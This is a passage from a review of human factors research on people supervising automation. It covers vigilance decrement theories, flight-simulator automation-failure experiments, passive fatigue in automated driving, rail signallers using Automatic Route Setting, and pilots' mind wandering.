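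Resource-control theory differs from Young and Stanton's malleable resources theory, in which low demand reduces a person's total attentional capacity. If supervisors still have their full capacity but are using some of it for other thoughts, a clear alarm might bring it back to the task almost at once. If their capacity has shrunk, they could remain impaired for a while even after they turn their full attention to the alarm. This difference would matter to a driver who has a few seconds to take over.

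Martínez-Pérez (2021) regards resource-control theory as the best current way to integrate the findings. The theory's weakest part is its claim that executive control declines. Thomson and colleagues suggest that people adopt less effortful strategies as they adjust to how rarely signals appear. Hemmerich and colleagues consider this explanation somewhat abstract, and note that the theory has some initial support but few tests. The theory also needs a measure of executive control that does not depend on missed signals, because otherwise researchers could explain any decline in detection by saying that control must have fallen.

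Another possibility is that people unconsciously weigh the value of continuing to watch against the value of doing or thinking about something else. In this opportunity-cost model, resources also stay constant, but motivation matters more. If the model is right, raising the reward for watching should improve performance. Hemmerich and colleagues report that it does, but only briefly. People may get used to the reward, or something besides motivation may limit how long they can keep watching.

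### The state of the debate

In their 2025 review, Hemmerich and colleagues found no single theory that accounts for all the evidence. As evidence for overload, they cite larger declines in harder tasks and after sleep loss. As evidence for underload, they cite reports of more off-task thought as the watch continued, and worse performance in some easy tasks than when people did two tasks at once. Some researchers reconcile these findings by distinguishing passive fatigue from active fatigue, which comes from prolonged hard work. This distinction allows for both kinds of failure, but it does not identify which one a given supervisor has.

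Part of the disagreement may come from treating different abilities as one. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish executive vigilance, the ability to detect rare signals and decide whether to respond, from arousal vigilance, the ability to react quickly to something that always requires the same response. As executive vigilance declines, people miss more signals, and as arousal vigilance declines, their reactions become slower and more variable. A supervisor looking for a subtle fault depends mostly on executive vigilance, while one waiting for an unmistakable alarm depends more on arousal vigilance. Caffeine, exercise and brain stimulation affect the two kinds of vigilance differently, so a countermeasure that helps one supervisor may do little for the other.

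Peter Hancock has raised a more basic objection, that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters force people to keep watching an artificial display. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that studies of automated driving and military surveillance have found similar declines, but they accept that more realistic experiments would better show how far laboratory results apply elsewhere. Even in the laboratory, the familiar curve of a steep fall followed by a levelling off often appears only in group averages and fits individuals poorly, so an employer could not use it to decide when a particular person needs a break.

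The result closest to an inverted U in the review comes from an experiment that compared low, intermediate and high mental load. Performance declined markedly over time at low and high load, but not at intermediate load. However, other researchers have not always replicated this result, and Adams's experiments showed that a detection rate can be steady without being high.

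## Flight-task experiments: why busy operators miss automation failures

Most vigilance experiments give people one thing to watch, but pilots and air traffic controllers usually have other work to do while they supervise automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied monitoring alongside other work, using a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. People missed many automation failures when they did two tasks by hand while automation did a third, but they caught failures very efficiently when monitoring the automation was their only task. Under a simple underload theory, the people with the least to do should have monitored worst.

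### Three jobs at once

The simulation, now called the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, shows several tasks in separate windows. In one, people use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred. In another, they switch pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. A third shows four engine gauges whose pointers fluctuate around the middle until a malfunction shifts one away. The automation normally detects the malfunction, turns on a red warning light and corrects the fault within four seconds. When the automation fails, a green "OK" light stays on, and the person has ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer and press a key.

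*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with this design in detail. Twenty-four adults did all three jobs in four 30-minute sessions. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, and the groups differed in how many the automation caught.

| Automation | Malfunctions it caught per block | Left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
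| Constant, low reliability | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

People with variable automation detected significantly more failures than people with constant automation in every block after the first ten minutes. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the automation stopped working altogether, so people had to detect all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant group then improved but still detected fewer than the variable group.

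People with constant automation did about equally well whether it missed two or seven of the 16 malfunctions in each block. There were only about six people at each level, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. But if the result is right, people were not simply matching their checks to the failure rate, even though automation that misses seven malfunctions needs frequent checking. Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first meet it and keep that attitude if the device keeps behaving the same way.

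Having three jobs can't fully explain the misses, because the same people detected most malfunctions when they did all three by hand, before the automation took over the gauges. Having more malfunctions to deal with may have helped them then, but the constant group still lagged behind when it had just as many after the automation stopped working. Detection seems to fall this far only when people have other work and also expect the automation to handle malfunctions.

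People with constant automation neglected the gauges, but their tracking and fuel management were no better than with variable automation. Either those measures were too coarse to show the effect of the attention this freed, or people did nothing useful with it.

Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, repeated the comparison with 80 non-pilots, using only the high level of reliability for the constant groups. In two 30-minute sessions, people detected 41% of failures with constant automation and 59% with variable automation. Training them with the automation for an hour instead of half an hour made almost no difference. People with variable automation also made more false alarms, so part of their advantage may have come from being more willing to respond. Participants rated their workload afterwards at an average of 59 out of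 100, which does not suggest that they had too little to do.

Because a failure lasts only ten seconds, the detection rate depends heavily on how often people check. Someone who glances at the gauges at regular intervals and always recognises a failure in progress would catch about 42% of failures (10/24) by looking every 24 seconds, and about 59% (10/17) by looking every 17 seconds. This seven-second difference could account for the whole gap between the two groups. However, looking in the right direction may not be enough. Singh and colleagues cite earlier experiments that moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, on top of the tracking task, and people still monitored them poorly.

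### When monitoring is the only job

In their single-task experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the tracking and fuel management tasks. People then detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. This is the strongest evidence against a simple underload explanation, because removing two manual tasks greatly reduces workload.

The people who only monitored were still far from idle. The pointers moved all the time, and if malfunctions came as often as in the multitask experiment, one occurred about every 38 seconds. Demand may have fallen only from high to moderate, as in the foggy-road experiment. The result is therefore evidence against adding work to a moderately busy monitor's job, but only weak evidence about a supervisor who sees nothing happen for hours.

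Smaller reductions in demand also seem to help. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people watch the gauges themselves while the computer took over either tracking or fuel management for ten minutes at a time. People responded to malfunctions significantly faster with one fewer manual task. They also detected more malfunctions, but this improvement just missed statistical significance. The benefits faded with practice.

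Stasch and Mack (2025), in *When automation fails*, had 48 people use a newer version of the simulation that added a radio task. On average, people responded correctly to 5.2 gauge signals when automation did the tracking reliably, compared with 4.8 when they tracked by hand. The priorities people were given had a larger effect. In some conditions, the experimenters told people to put tracking first and gave them higher scores for concentrating on it. In others, they encouraged people to attend to every task equally. People responded to an average of 4.7 gauge signals when tracking came first and 5.4 when all tasks were equal.

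In the earlier experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues told people to focus on tracking and fuel management once the automation had taken over the gauges. They also told people that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. Still, someone who rarely looked at the gauges was partly following instructions. People who only monitored had no competing instruction, so the instructions may explain some of the difference between doing one task and doing three.

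### A single failure, early or late

Even the most reliable automation in these experiments failed 12 times an hour. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave participants only one failure to detect in a 30-minute session, in either the first or the last ten minutes. One group did all three flight jobs, another only monitored the engine gauges, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

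| Task | Apparent demand | Detection late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vigilance task | Low | Worse than early |
| Engine gauges alone | Medium | Same as early |
| Gauges, tracking and fuel | High | Worse than early |

People doing three tasks were also worse at noticing the automation failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they controlled the engines themselves. Poor monitoring of automation therefore doesn't depend on repeated failures.

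The pattern over time resembles an inverted U, since performance held up only at the middle level of demand. But the simple vigilance task used different displays from the engine task, so its signal may have been harder to see or its display duller. Either difference, rather than low demand, could have made detection fall over time. Comparing the engine task with the three-job task is fairer because both use the same engine display, but this comparison covers only the right-hand side of the curve, where more work makes monitoring worse.

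The simple task may also not belong at the low end of the workload range. The students who inspected dots for Grier and colleagues had a very simple task too, but they rated their workload near the top of the scale. If the simple task in the 1996 experiment felt as demanding, the results would not form an inverted U when plotted against mental workload, even if they did against task demand.

A better experiment would give every group the same gauges and the same failure late in the session. One group would also do tracking and fuel-management tasks, a second would only watch gauges that malfunctioned often and were corrected by the automation, and a third would only watch gauges on which almost nothing happened. If the third group missed the failure more often than the second, low demand would be a much more convincing explanation.

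### Air traffic control with a computer aid

In an earlier study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tested for complacency and found little. They had 40 university students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours as sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths. The students had to report any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, and any aircraft whose altitude was replaced by three Xs.

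Half the students had a computer aid that alerted them to aircraft at the same altitude. It missed two of the 24 pairs, one about a quarter of an hour into the session and the other near the end. Thackray and Touchstone expected students with the aid to rely on it, search less, and so miss these two pairs more often than students without it. They expected the difference to grow during the session.

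| | Early pair: detected | Average time | Late pair: detected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the aid | 20 of 20 | 28.2 s | 15 of 20 | 26.0 s |
| Without the aid | 20 of 20 | 14.1 s | 16 of 20 | 23.9 s |

The aid made almost no difference to how many pairs the students detected, but it doubled the time they took to notice the early pair. By the end, the difference in detection time had nearly disappeared, mostly because students without the aid had slowed down. By then, students with the aid had also learned that it could miss a pair.

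These students had only one task, which may be why their result is closer to that of the 1993 single-task experiment than to that of the multitask one. The instructions also differed. Thackray and Touchstone told the students that backing up the aid was an important part of their task, and they suggest that this motivated the students to keep searching. Ratings of effort and attentiveness were similar with and without the aid.

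The students also had 90 seconds to notice each pair, compared with ten seconds for the engine gauges. Someone who checks every half minute will catch almost everything that lasts 90 seconds but only about a third of what lasts ten. If the aircraft had changed altitude again after 20 seconds, students with the aid would probably have missed more of the early pairs than the others did. People may therefore have monitored more similarly in the two lines of research than the detection rates suggest. The time a real supervisor has depends on the hazard, and a 14-second delay could matter a great deal in a car but very little in a chemical plant.

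Students with and without the aid detected fewer pairs late in the session. Over the session, their average boredom rating rose from 3.1 to 6.1 on a nine-point scale, and they became more tired and less attentive. Yet they never missed the three Xs and took no longer to find them. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that long monitoring of a crowded screen mainly impairs the detection of things that take some thought to see, such as two matching altitudes among 16 aircraft. They attributed this to fatigue from high visual demand. They also warned that real systems would fail far less often than their aid, and thought that definitive answers might need long field studies.

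### Rarer failures and newer experiments

Later laboratory research used more reliable automation. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and tested whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring was worse when the automation was more reliable, when people had more experience of it, and when the displays took more thought to monitor. The first two effects fit complacency, and could also fit underload if people with more reliable automation had less to do. The third suggests overload, because a more demanding monitoring task should have reduced underload.

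In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) varied workload more directly. Ninety-six people supervised displays whose automation was right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time, and they detected fewer automation failures when their workload was high. They also overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm puts something on the screen to check, but people have to find a missed problem themselves.

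In a follow-up study, *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2023), 73 people supervised three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, a false alarm that two thirds of participants caught and a miss that only 34% caught. Trust in the automation fell among people who noticed the errors and rose among those who did not. A supervisor who overlooks a failure may therefore take the session as further evidence that the system works. The experiment did not compare workloads, so the low detection rate could be due to complacency, too little to do or too much to watch.

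People's expectations of automation affect whether they notice a failure, even when they have never seen it fail. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, told people doing simulated air traffic control how reliable the automation would be, and then had it miss one conflict between aircraft. People were more likely to notice the miss if it came when they expected low reliability. The automation lowered their workload and made them feel less engaged, but, as in the 1992 experiment, they did no better at the tasks they still did by hand.

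Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, found signs of trouble from both directions. They had 204 students accept aircraft into a sector, hand them off and watch for conflicts over three half-hour sessions. The automation resolved conflicts by itself for half the students, while for the other half it only highlighted aircraft that might conflict and left the students to decide what to do. Both versions failed on six of 30 conflicts.

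Students whose automation did more took longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, which could reflect either underload or over-trust. But students also resolved fewer of these conflicts when they had recently rated their workload or fatigue higher than usual for them, which fits overload better. Griffiths and colleagues tested whether performance rose or fell with workload, not whether it peaked at a moderate level, so their results do not rule out an inverted U. An earlier experiment by the same group found no effect of workload. Greater trust than usual went with slower responses in that experiment but with more resolved conflicts in the 2025 one, so trust does not always harm monitoring.

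Most of these participants were students or other novices, who may have been less practised at dividing their attention than working pilots. *The Effect of Flight Expertise and Automation Reliability on Task Performance* (2026) compared flight experts with novices in the same kind of flight simulation. The experts monitored the automated gauges better at every level of reliability, without doing worse at tracking or fuel management. When the automation was highly reliable, they may have kept up their monitoring by working harder. Novices' detection rates are therefore a poor guide to how many failures a trained pilot would miss, though the extra effort could be hard to sustain on a long, uneventful flight.

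## Long supervision in cars, drone simulators and control rooms

People in the flight simulations usually had plenty to do, even when automation handled part of the work. Other researchers have had people supervise automation that needs almost nothing from them, for ten minutes to four hours. The best evidence that low demand slows people's responses comes from driving simulators. Experienced supervisors in control rooms seem to cope better, but nobody has counted enough real failures to know how many they miss.

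### Passive fatigue in simulated cars

Desmond and Hancock (2001), in *Active and Passive Fatigue States*, distinguished active fatigue, which comes from making continual adjustments, from passive fatigue, which comes from monitoring a system that rarely requires action. They expected automated driving to replace active fatigue with passive fatigue. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, treat fatigue from lack of sleep as a third kind, so even a well-rested driver could develop passive fatigue.

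Saxby, Matthews and colleagues (2013), in *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*, tried to produce both of Desmond and Hancock's kinds of fatigue in a simulator. In their first experiment, 108 students spent 10, 30 or 50 minutes in the simulator. One group had to correct for frequent gusts of wind, a second drove normally, and a third watched while the car drove itself. The third group also had to look out for a symbol that would signal an automation failure, but it never appeared.

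The students who watched the automation gave the lowest workload ratings and lost the most engagement, a measure that combines energy, interest and concentration. Engagement fell in the other groups too, and was lower after 50 minutes than after 10. By 50 minutes, students who drove normally found the task about as unchallenging as those who watched. This suggests that dull manual driving can produce a similar state, whereas Young has proposed that underload may occur only with automation.

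The students who watched did not report trying less hard or avoiding the task more than those who drove normally. Saxby and colleagues concluded that the students who watched had not simply given up. However, students may be reluctant to tell an experimenter that they stopped trying.

The second experiment tested whether passive fatigue affects safety. In it, 168 students spent 10 or 30 minutes in one of the same three conditions, then drove manually for four minutes on a straight road without wind. About two and a half minutes into this drive, a parked van pulled out in front of them.

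Students who had been watching the automation took an average of 1.38 seconds to brake, compared with 1.22 for those who had driven normally and 1.16 for those who had dealt with the wind. At 60 mph, a car travels about four metres in the 0.16 seconds separating the watchers from the normal drivers. The watchers took 1.02 seconds to steer, compared with 0.65 for the wind group. Most students hit the van, including all 28 who had watched the automation for half an hour.

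This is better evidence than Young and Stanton's braking experiment, in which drivers might have waited to see whether the automation would respond. Here, the automation was already off and everyone faced the same emergency with their hands on the wheel. The delay was also still present after the minute or so that Young thinks people need to recover their attention. If reduced attentional capacity caused the delay, that capacity must recover more slowly than Young estimates.

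Saxby and colleagues lean towards another explanation, which is that people with passive fatigue put too little effort into a task that seems easy. They cite an earlier simulator study in which fatigue made steering worse on straight roads but not on bends. If the drivers had lacked attentional resources, they should have had more trouble on the bends, where driving was harder. But the final drive in the 2013 experiment had only one level of difficulty, so it could not distinguish between the two explanations.

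Lack of practice might also explain part of the delay. The watchers had only a three-minute practice drive before the final one, while the others had spent an extra 10 or 30 minutes using the simulator's wheel and pedals. Before the van appeared, the watchers kept the car steadier in its lane than the wind group, so they were not generally clumsy, but steering steadily on an empty road takes different skills from an emergency stop. Giving every group half an hour of practice beforehand would help to test this explanation.

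The experiment comes close to a fair test of the inverted U because it has three levels of demand followed by the same emergency. Compared with normal driving, students responded more slowly after the least demanding drive but not after the most demanding one. The results support the left side of the curve but do not show a peak. Half an hour of driving in wind may have been too short to tire the students, and Saxby and colleagues warn that active fatigue could become more dangerous on longer drives.

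### Letting drivers choose

In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2012) tested whether drivers could avoid passive fatigue by choosing when to use automation. The study put 184 drivers through a monotonous 35-minute drive. Some could switch on full automation when they liked, and the others had to drive manually. In the last five minutes, everyone drove manually and faced an emergency.

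Having the option to use automation did not relieve fatigue or stress, and drivers who had it were slower to start steering in the emergency. Drivers who were tired before the drive were more likely to use the automation, but using it increased their distress. The drivers most likely to use automation may be the least able to take over from it, which counts against the common idea that automation helps tired drivers.

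The cause of the slower steering is uncertain. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that optional automation may distract drivers because they have to keep deciding whether to use it. McWilliams and Ward point out that workload ratings were similar with and without automation, but drivers who used it ended up less engaged. The experiment therefore links slow responses more clearly to disengagement than to low workload.

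### Short drives and few comparisons

Few experiments vary how long people supervise. Of the 20 papers in McWilliams and Ward's table, three compare drives of different lengths. One is a 2008 conference paper that reports on the same 168 students as the 2013 article by Saxby and colleagues. Another compares drives of 2, 5 and 10 minutes in 24 people. Almost all the table's evidence on the effect of longer supervision therefore comes from one research group's studies of students.

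None of the drives lasted more than an hour, which is short compared with the gaps between interventions in more reliable cars. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of public road trials in which safety drivers needed to interact with a highly automated car only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 mph.

In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, responses to a detection task began to deteriorate only after 40 minutes of automated driving, so a half-hour experiment would have missed the effect. Saxby and colleagues, however, found slower braking after half an hour. The difference may be due to the tests, because a driver who can still press a button promptly may not be ready to avoid a van.

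Having few emergencies also limits what researchers can detect. McWilliams and Ward describe an experiment in which 30 people met two emergencies per drive, and found no statistically significant difference between their responses with and without automation. With so few emergencies, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

### Four hours with simulated drones

Drone missions can be long and uneventful, and they are easier to simulate than long drives. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. Algorithms scheduled the vehicles' work, sometimes imperfectly, and needed operator input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

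Participants were distracted for almost half of the four-hour session, and became less able to keep their attention on the task over time. Yet they generally reacted faster to events generated by the system as the session went on. Practice may have made them faster. Reacting to an event is also easier than noticing that an algorithm has made a poor choice without any alert, so faster reactions do not show that people supervised the algorithms well.

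Distraction did not always harm performance. The second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of the session but kept switching back to the task, paying enough attention to help the automation when necessary. This strategy makes sense when a task needs attention every 10 to 30 minutes. Someone who checks every three minutes will notice a problem after a minute and a half on average, a delay that may not matter much in drone scheduling but would be disastrous in a car.

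A follow-up study, *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), tested whether alerts could bring distracted operators back to the task. Each participant completed two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The results suggested that alerts could help people who were distracted much of the time, but might not suit those who could already stay focused. An average over all participants could therefore hide that alerts help some operators and bother others.

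These studies are much closer to real supervision than a ten-minute drive, and they vary demand at the low end, which few other experiments do. But even the busiest condition required input only every ten minutes. The studies can show how people behave when they have little to do, but they had no moderately busy group to test whether more work would improve performance.

### Production cars on real roads

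People in simulators know that they cannot be hurt. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2023) studied the question on real roads. Participants drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, both manually and with partial automation. They did a detection task throughout each drive, and the researchers compared their response times over eight consecutive periods.

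Responses deteriorated during both manual and automated drives, but more so with automation. This was the main difference between the two modes, and a single average for each could conceal it. No such slowing appeared in the Delft road experiment, perhaps because its periods of automation were so short.

Response times also differed between cars and were slowest in the Volvo. Biondi and colleagues attribute this to the design of the cars' interfaces. If they are right, two cars with the same level of automation can place different demands on their drivers, and results from one brand may not apply to another. Some of the slowing could then come from drivers working out what the car is doing rather than from having too little to do.

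The study gives good evidence that detection performance declines on public roads as well as in simulators. It did not directly test whether drivers became worse at noticing hazards or automation failures, because researchers cannot safely stage these on public roads. As in earlier studies, the slower responses could come from either disengagement or the effort of monitoring.

Other evidence suggests that drivers disengage. McWilliams and Ward cite a study in which ten people driving on a real highway spent less time looking at the road ahead with partial automation than when driving manually. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes findings that drivers using partial automation disengage from driving and do more unrelated things, such as using a phone. A driver using a phone may be just as busy as before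 while giving less attention to the road.

### Rail signallers at work

Rail signallers in Britain have supervised automation for decades. They route trains through junctions and stations and try to keep delays down. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) can do this for all timetabled trains under normal conditions, setting routes from the timetable and determining which late train goes first. It does not display which route it will set next, so signallers rely on experience to judge when to intervene.

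For *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) watched 21 experienced signallers at eight workstations in four control centres. They made 24 observations of 90 minutes each and recorded the signaller's activity every five seconds. On average, signallers spent 48% of their time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on activities unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. They spent most of the remaining time planning and communicating.

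Balfe and colleagues distinguished active from passive monitoring by posture. Signallers spent 21% of the time in active monitoring, sitting up and looking at the screens, and 27% in passive monitoring, sitting back. Active monitoring was more common between interventions, when signallers seemed to expect more decisions, and passive monitoring was more common around breaks. Signallers often intervened after sitting back, so they were evidently still taking in some information.

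None of the signallers neglected monitoring for long. The longest anyone spent at the desk without doing any signalling work was 4 minutes 35 seconds, and nobody left the workstation for more than 2 minutes 55 seconds. But time on unrelated activities ranged from 4% to 66%, and individuals differed greatly even at the same workstation with nearly the same trains. Signallers who spent more time this way were more likely to have faith in ARS when they were unsure about one of its decisions. This could be justified confidence or complacency, and we could only tell which from a record of the decisions they should have corrected.

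Posture is also a crude measure of attention, since someone sitting upright can be daydreaming. These signallers were much busier than the drone operators. Their interventions lasted up to eight seconds on average, so 9% of a 90-minute observation amounts to at least 60 interventions, or about one every 90 seconds. The study shows how experts divide their attention when automation requires frequent intervention, rather than when they wait hours for a single failure.

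In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three levels of automation in an experiment with six signallers. They used the training simulator at a London signal box, where all six had worked for at least five years. At the highest level, ARS set the routes. At the middle level, the system sent trains along fixed paths unless the signaller changed them. At the lowest, the signaller set every route. Each session lasted half an hour, and halfway through, a researcher announced that a station platform had closed. Signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes.

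| Automation | Workload before closure | Workload after closure | Timetable performance | Passive monitoring per 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% | 365 seconds |
| Medium | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% | 236 seconds |
| Low | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% | 22 seconds |

More automation lowered workload and improved performance, with no sign of an inverted U. When the platform closed, signallers using ARS sat up, did less passive monitoring and began to intervene. They seem to have adjusted their attention to the demands of the task, as the signallers in the live observations did.

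The closure raised workload by about 1.9 points with ARS and by 1.1 points at each of the other two levels. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers using ARS had to become more involved and build up their picture of the situation, as Bainbridge's account of takeovers would predict. Their workload was still the lowest of the three, so the increase did not overload them.

However, the experiment is weak evidence against underload. A person announced the closure, so nobody had to notice a failure. The performance score measured how well trains kept to the timetable, and since ARS did much of the routing, a high score partly reflects how well the software worked. The score also covered the whole half-hour, so it could not show whether signallers using ARS coped worse after the closure. The experiment had only six signallers and 15 minutes of quiet running, so it could have missed all but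 the largest effects of low demand.

### Why control rooms look better than simulators

The task in which students hit a van and the one in which signallers coped with a closed platform measured different things, so comparing them may not reveal much about how laboratory and field differ. Field researchers who tested alertness on real roads found that it declined faster with automation. Only signallers had clearly milder results, and slow responses are also less dangerous in their job. An interlocking system prevents them from setting conflicting routes, so a slow response to an ARS decision is more likely to cause a delay than a collision. Signallers' breaks at the desk lasted 20 seconds on average, during which a car at 70 mph would travel more than 600 metres.

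Experience probably helps as well. The students in the van experiment were about 19 on average and had held a licence for three and a half years, and the automation was new to them. The signallers had used ARS for at least five years. They knew which situations it handled badly and could prevent some problems by blocking a section of track before ARS sent a train there. Balfe and colleagues note that laboratory automation is typically either on or off, whereas signallers can overrule ARS on one route and leave it to run the others. Signallers can therefore do something useful without taking over completely.

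Real work also offers more variety and higher stakes than a laboratory task. Signallers talk to colleagues, check the timetable and deal with late trains, and they answer for the delays they cause. If Hancock is right that dull displays and a lack of control create the vigilance decrement, the effects should be milder in such a job. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with Joel Warm and colleagues' view that automation makes a decrement more likely however good the display is, because it turns operators into monitors. Evidence from the signallers does not settle this disagreement, since ARS still leaves them plenty to do. High stakes do not guarantee attention, since drivers looked away even on real roads.

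The most serious problem with field studies is that they record too few failures. The live observations of signallers totalled 36 hours. If ARS made a serious mistake that a signaller had to catch once every 100 hours, the expected number in that time would be about a third of one. Researchers would need around 2,000 hours to observe 20. Even then, if signallers missed four of the 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. A supervisor who would miss a third of serious failures could therefore appear competent through months of observation.

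## Mind wandering while supervising automation

A supervisor who looks attentive may be thinking about something unrelated to the task. Psychologists call this mind wandering and usually measure it as task-unrelated thought. Automation is supposed to free people's attention for planning and checking. If their attention wanders instead, as resource-control theory would predict, supervisors could miss failures even though their attentional capacity is intact.

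### Thought probes

The standard way to measure mind wandering is the thought probe. A researcher or a computer interrupts the session every couple of minutes, and the person reports what they were just thinking about, usually by choosing from a short list of categories. The proportion of answers that are unrelated to the task estimates how often the person's mind wandered.

This estimate is rough for any one person. Someone whose mind wandered half the time could easily report it at anywhere from 6 to 14 of 20 probes. Each probe also captures a single moment, so it can't show how long a daydream lasted. People may be reluctant to admit to daydreaming or disagree about which thoughts count as related to the task.

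Like detection-response tasks, probes break up the monotony, which is a more serious problem for research on underload. McWilliams and Ward add that people who expect probes may start watching their own thoughts, and they cite research outside automated driving in which probes changed how often people's minds wandered. Probes are therefore better for comparing two conditions with the same interruptions than for measuring how much people's minds wander when nothing interrupts them.

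### Planning or daydreaming

In *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) used probes to find out what airline pilots do with the attention that automation frees. Eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging about 11,000 flying hours each, flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a NASA simulator. They had to cross two points on the route at set altitudes, and the second also at a set speed. The pilots chose between two levels of automation. At the higher level, the flight computer decided when to descend and managed the altitude and speed. At the lower level, the pilot decided when to descend and entered each target by hand. The computer steered the aircraft along the route at both levels.

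Each pilot answered eight probes, two minutes apart. For each probe, they reported whether they were thinking about the immediate task, something else to do with the flight (such as which approach they might be given later), or something unrelated.

| Situation at the probe | Answers | Immediate task | Rest of the flight | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
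| Higher automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing a target | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting a target | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Either pilot using the automation's controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Neither pilot using them | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

In this comparison, pilots using more automation thought less about the immediate task and more about planning the rest of the flight, while unrelated thought hardly changed. But only 24 answers came from the lower level of automation, so the true share of unrelated thought there could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. Pilots also tend to use less automation when they expect air traffic control to change its instructions, so they may have used the two levels in different situations.

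Unrelated thought depended more on how the flight was going. It was three times as common when pilots were meeting their targets as when they were missing them, and it almost disappeared while either pilot was operating the automation. Casner and Schooler concluded that pilots spend only some of their free time thinking about the flight. They warned that making automation work more smoothly might lead to more daydreaming.

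Thinking about the flight can include puzzling over why the automation is misbehaving, so it is not always useful planning. The experiment did not test whether pilots with more automation knew more about their situation. It probably underestimated daydreaming in ordinary flying, because an arrival is short and busy and the pilots knew someone was evaluating them.

### Missed altitude calls

The follow-up study, *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015), tested whether mind wandering leads to mistakes. On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors and must call out as the aircraft nears or leaves each assigned altitude. Sixteen experienced 747-400 pilots each served as the monitoring pilot for two arrivals and one approach, which averaged 16.5 minutes each. They missed 35 of 142 calls (25%), and only one pilot made all nine calls.

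Casner and Schooler's subtitle lists diligence, distraction and daydreaming as causes of monitoring failures, but the evidence for the three is very uneven. Diligence here means continuous watching, which is supposed to exhaust people. They found no decline during the sessions and attributed none of the misses to it. The sessions were short, though, and other duties rarely left pilots more than a few minutes of uninterrupted watching, so this was a weak test of exhaustion.

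The evidence for distraction is much stronger. Pilots made 82% of the calls that came due while they were only monitoring, but 42% of those that came due while they were talking or operating equipment. They were talking or operating equipment for 19% of all calls and 43% of missed calls.

Casner and Schooler linked 14 of the 35 misses to daydreaming, six of which also involved a distraction. This is weak evidence, because pilots reported unrelated thoughts at 36% of probes, so about 13 misses would have fallen near such a report by chance. Comparing the two phases of flight is more informative, because an approach has gaps in which no call is pending, while during an arrival the next altitude to watch for follows immediately after the last one. The table shows how many calls pilots made, grouped by what they reported at the next probe.

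| Phase | Thinking about the flight | Thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 53 of 58 (91%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Approach | 16 of 23 (70%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

Daydreaming was associated with more missed calls during arrivals and fewer during approaches. Even if daydreaming caused the whole difference during arrivals, it would account for only about 5 of the 12 misses, because pilots who were thinking about the flight also missed calls. Pilots' answers to probes *before* a call did not predict whether they would make it, perhaps because the question reminded them that a call was coming.

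### Simulated drones and a simulated car

In their 2017 review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Jonas Gouraud, Arnaud Delorme and Bruno Berberian suggested that people give less attention to a reliable system because they don't seem to be needed, and that unrelated thoughts use up the attention this frees. They left open whether complacency comes before daydreaming or results from it. They also wrote that Casner and Schooler found more daydreaming with higher automation, but neither study of pilots found this.

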